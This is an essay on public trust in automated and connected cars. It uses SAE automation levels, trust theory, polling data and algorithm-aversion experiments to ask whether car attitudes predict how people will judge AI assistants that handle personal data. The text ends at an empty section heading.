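# Public trust in automated and connected cars, and what it shows about how people will judge AI systems that handle personal data

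## Driverless cars, connected cars and AI assistants: the comparison and its terms

A driverless car drives itself, with no human ready to take over. For over a decade, pollsters and academic researchers have asked people whether they would ride in one, and many have said no. More recently, researchers have also asked about connected cars, driverless or not, which send data about themselves, their drivers or their surroundings to the maker or to others. People who refuse say they fear that the car will malfunction, dislike giving up control, object to the data collection, or distrust the company that made the car.

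People can raise much the same complaints about AI assistants, meaning chatbots and voice assistants that answer requests and may store or reuse what a user tells them. The car surveys might therefore predict how the public will judge what assistants do with personal data. Testing this first requires separating the different meanings of "car", "trust" and the question "would you use one?"

### Who drives

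The usual scale of driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, a worldwide association of engineers. The scale's six levels differ in how the machine and the person share the driving.

| Level | Who does what | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | The person drives | An ordinary car, even one with automatic emergency braking |
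| 1, driver assistance | The system controls either steering or speed, and the person does the rest | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead |
| 2, partial automation | The system steers and controls speed, and the person must keep watching the road | A Mercedes that follows a route across town under its driver's eye |
| 3, conditional automation | The system drives in set conditions, and the person must retake control when asked | A BMW in a motorway jam while its driver watches a film |
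| 4, high automation | The system drives within set limits and can bring the car to a safe stop by itself | A Waymo robotaxi |
| 5, full automation | The system drives wherever a typical human driver could | None yet; it would be a car that takes a sleeping passenger to any address |

Only Levels 4 and 5 count as driverless. A passenger can easily miss the difference between Levels 2 and 3. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a Mercedes system that can take a car through a city from start to destination but is still Level 2, because the driver has to supervise the whole way. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, sums up the driver's job at that level as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3 the driver may look away. In Germany, drivers could watch a film or read a book in slow motorway traffic, at up to 60 km/h in a BMW 7 Series and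 95 km/h in a Mercedes S-Class, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, a German news report from 2026.

Hardly anyone has used Level 3, though. BMW and Mercedes have dropped it from the revised versions of those two models, heise reported. Volkswagen was testing Level 3 cars in Hefei, China, by October 2026, but its permit does not let it sell them, according to Lambert (2026), *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*. NHTSA lists neither Level 4 nor Level 5 as available on cars that consumers can buy, so people who encounter driverless cars mostly do so as robotaxi passengers.

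A level is also a poor guide to how capable a car is. SAE International notes that airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while driving at Level 3 on open roads in bad weather is much harder. The conditions in which a system may operate can narrow suddenly while its level stays the same. In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States but kept its cars driverless on other roads, after California regulators intervened over incidents in construction zones (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

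### Who receives the data

Automation is about who drives and connection is about who receives data. A car can have either without the other. A car with no automation can send its maker its location and a record of every hard stop, while adaptive cruise control can work from the car's own radar without sending data to anyone. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" partly because it obscures whether a car depends on communication with the outside.

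Carmakers often sell automation and connectivity together. BMW's Level 3 system used a live map and a 5G link to the company's cloud, and buyers could get it only with BMW's connected services, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*. Someone who turned that option down might have disliked the automation, the data link, or both, and a yes-or-no question about the car would not show which.

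Perceived risk, the harm a person expects, divides into safety risk and privacy risk. A car that drives itself mainly makes people think of safety risk, while a car that reports on its driver makes them think of privacy risk. An AI assistant that stores conversations is most like the connected car, because it poses a privacy risk but no crash risk. There are many findings about driverless cars, but they apply less directly to assistants than findings about connected cars do.

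### Trust, acceptance, reliance and calibration

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of trust. *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles* (Naiseh, Clark and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of research on trust in organisations that found 129 definitions in 171 papers. The standard account of trust in machines is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something.

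They place this attitude in a chain that they take from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour so far as circumstances allow. Three of the terms needed here sit at different points on that chain:

- Trust is willingness to depend on a system or organisation when it could do harm. It is an attitude.
- Acceptance is a stated intention to use or buy a product, or approval of its use by others.
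- Reliance is actual use, whatever people say about it.

Many researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. Lee and See class this willingness as an intention, and they warn that mixing trust with intention or behaviour makes it hard to separate the effects of trust from those of workload or self-confidence. The definition avoids this problem as long as "willingness" means a state of mind and not a plan to get into the car.

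Calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how well it performs. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when trust falls short. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is that some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and risked losing the benefits.

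A person's trust in driverless cars can differ from their acceptance of them and their reliance on them. Imagine a nurse in San Francisco who answers a pollster's questions honestly. She rates her trust in driverless cars at three out of ten. She says she would not choose to use one, but that the city should allow them for people who want them. Yet she took a robotaxi home eleven times last month, because she finishes work at two in the morning, when the buses had stopped and she could not find a taxi. Her trust is low and her reliance is high, while her acceptance depends on whether the pollster asks about using the cars or allowing them.

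We can't tell from her answers whether her trust is well calibrated, because that depends on how safely the robotaxis drive. Her three out of ten is distrust if they drive very well, but it may be about right if they drive badly. If she gives the partial automation in her own car nine out of ten and reads messages while it steers, she overtrusts it, even though she doubts robotaxis. Naiseh and colleagues argue that trust at one level of automation may not carry over to the others, and they cite evidence that the public is confused about the human's job in an automated car.

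People can also trust a system without relying on it. BMW dropped its €6,000 Level 3 option, citing limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise. Low reliance for those reasons is not evidence of low trust.

### Trust in the machine and trust in the company

A person can think a machine works well and still distrust the people behind it. Lee and See's three bases for trust in automation help separate these judgments. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it. Process is how the system works and whether that suits the task. Purpose is why its designers built it. To judge purpose, a person asks whether the system exists for their benefit, which is close to asking about the designers' motives.

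Lee and See sort the qualities that earlier researchers had named as grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. They put discreetness and confidentiality under process, beside integrity and openness. Braking in time for a pedestrian is performance, while how a company intends to use a driver's location history or a user's conversations is closer to purpose. A good driving record or a run of correct answers doesn't show that a company will keep personal data confidential or what it intends to do with it.

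Evidence from workplaces suggests that people keep such judgements apart. Research reviewed by Lee and See found that trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in the organisation depends on its support and fairness. They also find no reliable relationship between trust in general and trust in a specific party. The split may not be as clean for cars and software, where many people could not say which company wrote what. Still, an answer to "do you trust driverless cars?" could be about the car's brakes or the company's management, and the survey figure alone does not show which.

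### The inference from cars to assistants

With the terms in place, the forecast becomes an argument:

1. People reject some cars because they fear malfunction, dislike losing control, object to data collection or distrust the maker.
2. People have the same reasons to object to AI assistants.
3. So people will judge AI assistants as they judge those cars.

Line 3 follows from the first two lines only if the same reasons matter in both cases, those reasons carry about the same weight, and people adjust their trust to evidence in the same way. The argument does not require spillover, in which one system's conduct changes people's attitudes to another, because people can judge two systems in similar ways without either judgement causing the other.

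Worries about cars and AI assistants can share a broad label but differ in detail. "Loss of control" in a car means that someone else controls the steering and brakes. With an assistant, it more likely means that users cannot tell where their words have gone or get them back. "Malfunction" may mean a crash in a car, but a wrong answer or a leaked conversation with an assistant. Showing that the worries are the same therefore takes evidence beyond the matching labels.

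Researchers use statistical models of acceptance to try to measure how much each concern matters. If, for illustration, safety accounted for nine tenths of refusals to ride in driverless cars and data collection for one tenth, an AI assistant that collects a lot of personal data but poses no crash risk would face only the objections behind that one tenth. The overall refusal rate for cars would then badly overstate the resistance to expect. If the proportions were reversed, that rate would be a fair guide.

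The condition about evidence looks the least likely to hold. Crashes leave wreckage, police reports and news stories, but the misuse of personal data often leaves nothing the person affected could notice. Naiseh and colleagues cite a study of German drivers in which experience was associated with lower perceived risk in general but did not change the perceived risk from data handling. This is a single study in one country, but if familiarity reduces one worry about a car and not the other, there is little reason to expect a car's safety record and an assistant's privacy record to affect opinion in the same way.

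Some theory also supports this. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak et al., 2017) draws on several earlier models of trust in automation to argue that people's trust should vary with the domain of the technology. It notes that earlier research had not compared domains within a single study. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, likewise describes attitudes to AI as highly sensitive to what the AI is for. People tend to be more supportive where it seems to add to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical where it seems to replace judgement or threaten rights.

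The best reason to take the inference seriously comes from the same review, in which Biały and colleagues report that trust in institutions can act as a proxy for confidence in the AI systems themselves. If people judge the company first and the product second, they might well reach similar judgments about cars and assistants from similar companies. Alphabet, for example, owns both Waymo and Google, which makes the Gemini assistant.

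### What a survey percentage can show

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from surveys. Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed relied on them, while 12.4% used survey experiments, in which researchers vary what respondents read or hear and compare the answers. A well-drawn survey is good at estimating how many people in a population would give a particular answer to a question at a given time.

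Polls are less good at predicting what people will do. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. This does not contradict polls in which most people decline to ride, because the figure counts rides, not riders, and a regular commuter can take forty a month. It also leaves out everyone who lives where Waymo does not operate. But the count does show behaviour, which polls do not, and someone who tells a pollster they would never ride may change their mind when it is raining.

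SAE International lists three things that people mean by "self-driving": that no driver is present, that no user is doing the driving, or that a system is doing any part of it. One respondent asked about "self-driving cars" may therefore picture an empty front seat, while another pictures a neighbour's Mercedes that does some of the driving. Polls that use different terms can differ by many percentage points even if opinion has not changed.

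Survey totals for two separate views do not show how many people hold both. Suppose that 60% of a sample would refuse a driverless car and that 60% of the same sample distrust AI assistants with their data. The share who hold both views could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so as few as a third of those who refuse the car, or as many as all of them, might distrust the assistant. If the two views were statistically independent, 36% of the sample would hold both. In general, if the two shares are *a* and *b*, the overlap is at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. Finding the actual overlap requires a table that cross-tabulates each person's two answers, but published reports often give only the totals.

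People who hold both views may not hold them for the same reason. Some people are more trusting than others, and Lee and See report, from research on trust between people, that this general tendency matters most when a situation is ambiguous and less as a relationship develops. Most respondents have never sat in a driverless car, and few can see what happens to their chat history, so their two answers could agree because both reflect temperament. That agreement might weaken once people have ridden in the cars and used the assistants for a few years.

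## How many people trust driverless cars

Roughly one American adult in four would feel at least somewhat comfortable riding in a driverless car. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults about this in February 2026. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 7% would be extremely or very comfortable, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 71% not too or not at all comfortable. That last group includes the 43% of all respondents who chose "not at all".

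The Transportation Heartbeat of America, a national survey of 8,567 adults, ran in February and March 2026. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports that 24.7% said they would be somewhat or very comfortable riding alone in a driverless car, on a five-point scale. Pew's result is nearly the same, at 23%, when it includes people who were "somewhat comfortable". Without them, Pew's figure is 7%.

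Batur and Pendyala also report that about as many people were comfortable driving alongside a driverless car (24.5%) or walking or cycling near one (22%), but only 16.1% were comfortable sharing a ride in one with strangers. The car drives the same way whoever is in the back seat, so a good part of the discomfort with sharing a ride must be about the strangers. Most polls don't mention other passengers, and respondents have to imagine the ride for themselves.

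### Why polls from the same period disagree

Other pollsters have asked about owning a driverless car, wanting to ride in one, or being afraid of one. Gallup's poll of October 2025, published in April 2026, was partly about ownership, according to James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*. YouGov asked 1,112 US citizens a long list of questions in May 2026, which it published as *Driverless Cars* (2026). AAA, the American motoring organisation, asks drivers whether they would be afraid. It interviewed more than 1,000 drivers in January 2025, according to FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

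| Source | Fieldwork and sample | Subject of the question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | February 2026, 5,119 adults | Comfort with riding | 23% at least somewhat comfortable, 71% not |
| Batur and Pendyala | February–March 2026, 8,567 adults | Comfort with riding alone | 24.7% comfortable |
| YouGov | May 2026, 1,112 adult citizens | Wanting to ride, given the chance | 32% would, 4% already had, 55% would not |
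| James | October 2025, US adults | Owning or leasing | 19% would, 73% would rather own a car they drive |
| FI Showroom | January 2025, over 1,000 drivers | Fear of riding | 61% afraid |

Gallup's 19% is lower than YouGov's 32% at least partly because owning a driverless car is a bigger commitment than riding in one. Someone may be happy to take a driverless taxi from the airport but not want to own a driverless car. Gallup's respondents could also say that they would prefer to own a car they drive themselves. A person who enjoys driving would pick that answer, so it doesn't necessarily show distrust.

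Whether a survey asks about fear or comfort also matters. A person can be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car without being afraid, so fewer people are likely to report fear than discomfort. The figures fit this, with 61% afraid in AAA's survey and 71% uncomfortable in Pew's, though the surveys were a year apart and differed in other ways.

AAA's 2025 survey let respondents say they were afraid, unsure or trusting. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that only 13% would trust a driverless car, while 61% were afraid and 26% were unsure. In Pew's survey, only about 6% were unsure or gave no answer. Some of AAA's unsure drivers would presumably have told Pew they were "somewhat comfortable" and others "not too comfortable", but the split is unknown. The share of AAA's drivers who did not express trust is therefore 61%, or 87% if the undecided are included.

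AAA reports on drivers, while Pew surveys all adults, but this difference probably has little effect on the trust figures. If one adult in ten didn't drive, and 26% of non-drivers trusted driverless cars compared with 13% of drivers, trust among all adults would be 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 26 = 14.3%, only 1.3 points above the figure for drivers.

YouGov's May survey shows most clearly how wording affects the results, because the same people answered every question. Of those surveyed, 32% were enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars, 31% would support driverless taxis in their own city or town, and 29% would feel safe as a passenger. Only 7% thought a driverless car was currently safer to ride in than a car driven by an average person, while 65% thought the reverse. Since 32% would want a ride, at least a quarter of the sample would ride in a driverless car without believing it safer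 than an ordinary one. This isn't irrational, since people also accept lifts from friends who drive no better than average.

Surveys disagree even on the factual question of how many people have ridden in a driverless car. In October 2025, 10% of Gallup's respondents said they had. Four months later the figure was 5% in Pew's survey and 7% in the Transportation Heartbeat survey, and in May 2026 it was 4% in YouGov's. The share of people who have ever ridden in one could hardly have halved in a few months. The samples may have differed, but some respondents probably also counted rides in cars that were not driverless. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*, on AAA's 2023 survey, reports that 22% of Americans expected driver-support systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without any supervision. Someone who believes that might count a trip in a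 friend's Tesla as a driverless ride.

The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, between February and May 2026. Most remained sceptical of the cars' safety, and only 5% had recently used a driverless ride-hailing service, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Low trust is therefore not confined to places without robotaxis. Riders say they are far more comfortable with the cars, but so few residents had ridden recently that it is hard to compare riders with non-riders.

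### AAA's series since 2016

Repeated surveys by a single organisation avoid some of these problems, and AAA has asked about fear since 2016. That year, three in four US drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, Automotive Fleet reported. The share was the same a year later, according to Augusta Free Press' *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars*, but had fallen to 63% by late 2017. AAA estimated that 20 million more drivers would now trust such a car, and Korosec (2018) wrote in *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don’t Trust Self-Driving Cars* that fears were beginning to wane.

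In early April 2018, AAA surveyed 1,014 adults by phone and found that 73% of drivers were afraid of driverless cars. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) described this as a significant rise. The share was 55% in 2022 and rose to 68% in 2023, then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. AAA does not seem to have published a 2026 edition of the survey.

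Some of these changes are too small to interpret. With two random samples of 1,000 people and shares in this range, chance alone can easily produce a difference of about 4 points, and weighting the answers to match the population widens that margin. The drop from 68% to 66% could be due to chance, and the drop from 66% to 61% is borderline. The rises of 10 points in 2018 and 13 points in 2023 are too large to be due to chance.

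Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, attributes the 2018 rise to several high-profile crashes, two of them fatal. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a Tesla driver died in California while using Autopilot. Neither car was driverless in the sense used here, since Uber's had a safety driver aboard and Autopilot is partial automation. But much of the news coverage confused such cars with driverless ones, and the public may well have done the same.

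The crashes quite plausibly frightened people, and the timing fits, but the surveys are weak evidence of it. AAA questioned different people each time, so nobody knows whether any particular person became more afraid after reading about Arizona. There was also no comparison group that had missed the news. The result just before the crashes may also have been unusually low. Fear had been near 75% in both earlier surveys, fell to 63% without any obvious cause, and was at 73% a few months later. If the 63% was partly a fluke, some of the rise would have happened without the crashes.

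The crash explanation fits the later years poorly. AAA did not expect the jump in fear between 2022 and 2023, the largest in these figures. The best-known robotaxi accident came afterwards, in October 2023, when a driverless car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. AAA's next survey, in early 2024, found slightly fewer people afraid than the one before the accident. AAA's Greg Brannon still linked the fear of recent years to "numerous and well-publicized incidents", according to The Georgia Virtue's *AAA survey*. A steady run of bad news may matter more than any one crash, but that explanation could fit almost any year's figure.

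The share of respondents who were unsure rose from 7% in April 2018 to 26% in January 2025. Over the same period, the share who were afraid fell from 73% to 61%, and the share who would trust the car fell from 20% to 13%. Opinion therefore improved by one measure and worsened by the other. People may really have become less certain. The survey format may also have changed the result, because telephone interviewers often record "unsure" only when someone volunteers it, while online forms list it as a choice.

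Other studies don't suggest that trust grew over the period. In a separate study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, AAA's research charity, comfort with robotaxis declined between 2019 and 2025, while comfort with fully automated trains and subways increased (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, 2026). In June 2026, the market-research firm J.D. Power reported that consumer confidence had stalled, even though awareness of the cars was still growing (*Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled*, 2026).

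### Expecting driverless cars without wanting one

Gallup asked Americans the same questions about driverless cars in 2018 and 2025. The share who expected the cars to be in common use within five years rose from 19% to 31%, James reports, and another 34% in 2025 expected it within six to ten years. The share who would own or lease one was 19% in both years, but people became more doubtful about safety. The share who thought roads would be safest if all or most cars were driverless fell from 28% to 19%, while the share who preferred all or mostly human drivers rose from 47% to 58%.

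People can expect driverless cars without wanting one, just as someone can be certain that an airport will expand and still not want to live near it. Their expectations are forecasts about what other people, companies and regulators will do, and someone who keeps seeing Waymo's cars on the news has good reason to revise them. So a rise in the number of people who say that driverless cars are coming does not mean that more people accept them, let alone trust them.

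YouGov's more recent figures are slightly more favorable. *Driverless Cars* (YouGov, 2025) reports that 25% of 1,164 US citizens were enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars in September 2025. By May 2026 the share was 32%. The two surveys have margins of error of 3.7 and 3.9 points, which give a margin of √(3.7² + 3.9²), or about 5.4 points, for the difference between them. The 7-point rise exceeds that margin, which suggests it is more than noise.

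The same test can be applied to the other questions that YouGov repeated:

| YouGov question | September 2025 | May 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic about their development | 25% | 32% | +7 |
| Worried about their use | 75% | 69% | −6 |
| Support driverless taxis in own city or town | 24% | 31% | +7 |
| Expect more deaths and injuries if widespread | 42% | 34% | −8 |
| Would feel safe as a passenger | 25% | 29% | +4 |
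| Would want to ride (excluding those who had) | 29% | 32% | +3 |

Only the first four of the six changes are larger than the margin. People seem to have become more comfortable with having driverless cars around, but it is less clear that they have become more comfortable with getting into one. This is consistent with Gallup's finding that what people expect can differ from what they want. However, all the answers to a given survey come from one sample, so if the May respondents happened to be unusually relaxed about technology, every row would shift together. YouGov also draws its respondents from people who have signed up to take surveys, and it weighted the results by region in May but not in September.

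The rise, if real, seems recent. Enthusiasm was 26% in March 2025, according to an earlier edition of YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025). That survey and the May 2026 one both came before Waymo's freeway pause in November, so neither measures how people reacted to the pause.

### Differences between countries

In November 2026 YouGov published a study of eight countries, in which Britons were the most wary of driverless cars, with 73% uneasy about them (*How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains*). The other countries were France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Singapore, Spain and the United States. Singapore stood out, with 43% giving a positive opinion (AutoSpies, *The Verdict Is In And The Brits Lead The World In Detesting*, 2026). Most Londoners, who had only recently begun to see robotaxis, were also uncomfortable.

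It is unclear what the 73% are uneasy about. AutoSpies, reposting an Auto Express article, describes them as uncomfortable with driverless cars being allowed on British roads. The magazine's own summary of the article, *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026), refers instead to riding in one, and adds that Britons fear job losses most. Someone who worries about taxi drivers' jobs might still trust the car completely. In a separate YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, 79% had little or no trust in driverless taxis, while 59% said they would not be comfortable in one under any circumstances.

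Britain has not always come last, and the ranking depends heavily on which countries a pollster includes. In 2020 the car-parts maker Continental found Americans the least comfortable with giving up control of the car (*The benefits of autonomous driving are increasingly being seen*). An earlier YouGov study asked people in 18 markets whether they were looking forward to buying a driverless car. In Britain and France 17% said they were, compared with 18% in Germany, 19% in the United States, 58% in India and 61% in Mexico. But YouGov notes that its Mexican and Indian samples were urban and did not represent the whole country, so comparing them with a sample of all Britons partly measures the difference between city-dwellers and the general population.

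The results also don't line up neatly with wealth or experience of the technology. The World Risk Poll of 2021 asked people whether they would feel safe in a self-driving car. In every country polled, more people said no than yes, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation, the charity behind the poll. Denmark had the highest share who would feel safe, at 45%, while Afghanistan and the United Arab Emirates were both at 44%. It is hard to think of a national trait shared by Danes and Afghans that would explain this. The question must have been almost entirely hypothetical for many respondents.

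Trust also often varied substantially within countries. BusinessLIVE (2022) reports that 35% of people worldwide with education beyond secondary school would feel safe in a driverless car, compared with 25% of those with primary education or less. At each level of education, people with internet access were at least nine percentage points more likely to feel safe than those without it. A country's average therefore depends partly on its residents' education and internet access, and can change as these do.

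Questions also vary between and within international polls. A survey of more than 5,000 people in six European countries, commissioned by the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, found that only 13% would trust an autonomous car enough to take a trip with nobody at the wheel. Yet in the same survey, 63% of respondents in Spain and 34% in the UK said they would travel in an autonomous car, according to Auto Express' *Only 13% of Europeans would get in a self-driving car, survey finds*. These figures almost certainly come from different questions, and some of those who accept an "autonomous" car may again be picturing a human in the driving seat.

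The International Social Survey Programme, a collaboration of research institutes, asked people in 29 countries the same question about how comfortable they would be in a driverless car, on a scale from 0 to 10. An average of 57% gave a score between 0 and 3, which Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, count as uncomfortable. Japan and South Korea were among the more comfortable countries, and the Philippines had the highest concern. The interviews took place between late 2022 and early 2026, so differences between countries could partly reflect when people were interviewed.

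Bautista and colleagues estimate that only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes lies between countries, with the rest between people in the same country. Knowing someone's country is therefore a poor guide to that person's answer. Countries can still differ a good deal, however. Under the usual formula for this kind of statistical model, a 6% share would mean that about 46% of people are uncomfortable in a country one standard deviation below the average, and about 68% in a country one standard deviation above it.

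The programme used the same 0-to-10 scale to ask about having an operation performed by a robot, and about half of respondents were uncomfortable with the idea. Americans were more uneasy than average about driverless cars but close to average about robotic surgery, so their unease about the cars was not simply a general wariness of machines that do human work.

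## Fear of malfunction and loss of control

Many drivers who would not ride in a driverless car still want automated features in their own next car. In AAA's 2025 survey, 53% of US drivers said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi, but 64% definitely or probably wanted automatic emergency braking and 59% wanted lane-keeping assistance (Carrier Management, 2025). At least 17% of drivers must therefore have wanted emergency braking but rejected robotaxis. These drivers can't object to machines controlling cars as such, because emergency braking takes over at the most dangerous moment of a trip.

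Few people refuse automated cars because they would miss driving. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites a 2017 Pew poll that asked reluctant people for their reasons. The most common were lack of trust (42%) and safety (30%), while only 9% said they enjoyed driving.

If a partly automated car drifts towards a barrier, its driver can grab the wheel. In a driverless car, the same fault causes a crash unless another part of the system corrects it. This makes fear of malfunction hard to separate from dislike of losing control, because having control partly protects against malfunction. Someone who was certain that the car would never fail would have less use for control.

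### Worries at each level of automation

The AAA Foundation's study by Zhang and colleagues compares these worries across levels of automation. Each summer from 2019 to 2025, the Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people aged 16 and over through an online panel that represents the US population. Respondents watched a video explaining the levels before they answered, and the researchers kept only licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of the video. This reduces the confusion over terms found in other polls, but it also means the results describe drivers who had just been given a short explanation of the technology.

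Malfunction was the most common worry at every level from 2 to 5. At Level 2 it led by a hair, with 47.2% of drivers very or extremely concerned about it and 46.8% about the price. The gap was much wider for a car that drives itself anywhere:

| Very or extremely concerned, 2025 | Level 2 | Level 5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 47.2% | 80.6% | +33.4 |
| Hacking | 36.0% | 68.1% | +32.1 |
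| Price | 46.8% | 71.7% | +24.9 |
| Data privacy | 39.6% | 61.4% | +21.8 |

The privacy row is odd because the survey described this worry as tracking where you are and how much you drive, which a Level 2 car can do just as well. Some drivers may assume that a more capable car collects more data. Or people who dislike the idea of a driverless car may rate every worry on the list higher, in which case a high privacy score is weak evidence that privacy is what puts them off.

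At Level 2, 32.6% of drivers worried about lack of control, fewer than the 44% who worried about relying on the system too much. This makes sense because the driver of a Level 2 car is still in charge.

Between 2019 and 2025, more drivers came to trust Level 2 to avoid a crash, and every worry about it declined. Trust in driverless cars (Levels 4 and 5) fell over the same period. When the Foundation asked which level drivers would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier, the share choosing Level 2 ranged from 20% to 26% and rose over time. No other level showed a statistically significant trend.

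Most of these comparisons involve different people each year, but 316 drivers answered at both the start of the period (2019 or 2020) and the end (2024 or 2025). Their preference for Level 2 rose from 24% to 32%, while their preference for Level 4 or 5 fell from 34% to 25%. More than half of those who first chose Level 4 or 5 later chose a lower level. Some of this is expected, because people who start at the top can only move down, and careless answers tend to drift towards the middle. But carelessness alone should lead about as many people to move to the driverless levels as away from them, and 54 moved away while 27 moved to them. The 316 drivers do not represent the country, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

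The Foundation also asked how comfortable drivers would be with full automation in different kinds of transport. Comfort fell for robotaxis, privately owned cars, rental cars and buses. The only exception was subways and trains, where comfort was highest.

Passengers don't drive buses or trains, so automating either takes no control away from them. If people mainly objected to giving up control, they should feel much the same about automated buses and automated trains. The difference in how they feel fits a fear of what can go wrong on an open road better than a wish to drive, because a train runs on rails and can't swerve into a cyclist. Familiarity may also matter, since some cities have run automated trains for decades.

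### Being able to step in

A taxi passenger doesn't control the car, but can tell the driver to stop, has a fair idea of what drivers usually do, and knows whom to blame after a crash. "Loss of control" in a driverless car can mean the loss of any of these, and the evidence for each is different.

People say they want someone who can intervene. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a US market-research group, surveyed 8,000 voters in May 2025. Their biggest concerns were the "lack of human judgment" and having no person there if something went wrong (Molla, Sherwood News). *Most people still don't want anything to do with robotaxis* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that when the group asked about Tesla's robotaxis in March 2026, 84% were uncomfortable with the company's removal of safety monitors, the employees who ride along to watch the car. A safety monitor gives the passenger no control, so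 many people want a human to be able to step in, even if it isn't them.

In forecasting experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found a tendency they named in the title of their paper, *Algorithm Aversion*. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Many then chose the human forecaster even though they had watched the algorithm do better.

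Algorithm aversion is not a general dislike of algorithms. Most participants who had no information about the algorithm's performance chose to use it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, even argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, citing everyday reliance on tools such as search engines and spell-checkers. Both positions can be right if aversion mostly begins after people have seen an error. That would be a problem for driverless cars, because few Americans have ridden in one, but a great many have seen one go wrong on the news without seeing the thousands of uneventful trips in between.

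In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts. They asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and paid them up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model, but the researchers warned them that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was used by 32% of participants who could not change its forecasts, 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. The people who could make changes also predicted better and earned more, because more of them used the model.

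A follow-up with 816 people online varied how much they could change:

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who used the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

The option to adjust forecasts by 2 percentiles attracted almost as many people as the option to adjust them by 10, even though 2 percentiles hardly matters when the model is typically off by 17.5. Those who could adjust by 2 moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. Apparently people wanted some say in the result and didn't much care how large it was. In a third study, with 818 people, those who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, thought better of the model, and were more willing to use an algorithm again.

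Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the main result with a different forecasting task. In another experiment, people were also more willing to use the forecasts of a previous participant, who was not an expert, when they could edit them. The effect therefore seems to apply to advice that people know to be imperfect, whether it comes from a machine or a person.

The equivalent in a robotaxi might be a button that makes the car pull over, or a setting for a gentler driving style. The comparison is loose because a forecaster has time to think about each student and a bad adjustment costs a few cents, while a passenger who sees a lorry coming has about a second to react.

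### Being able to predict the car

People can also feel out of control because they don't know what the car will do next, though there is less evidence for this. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2021) cites several earlier surveys in which people worried about how driverless cars would behave in unexpected situations, and a study in which people worried that the cars would not share their drivers' morals in a dangerous situation.

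Zhang and colleagues suggest that public doubts have been fed by news of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses, passing through active police scenes and making illegal U-turns. Human drivers do these things too, but usually for reasons other people can guess, such as being drunk, lost or in a hurry. A bystander who sees a robotaxi drive into a police scene can't guess why it did so or what else it might do. This could be part of why people lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a human after one error, but the surveys don't test it. A test would have to compare equally safe cars that differ only in how predictable they are.

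### Having someone to blame

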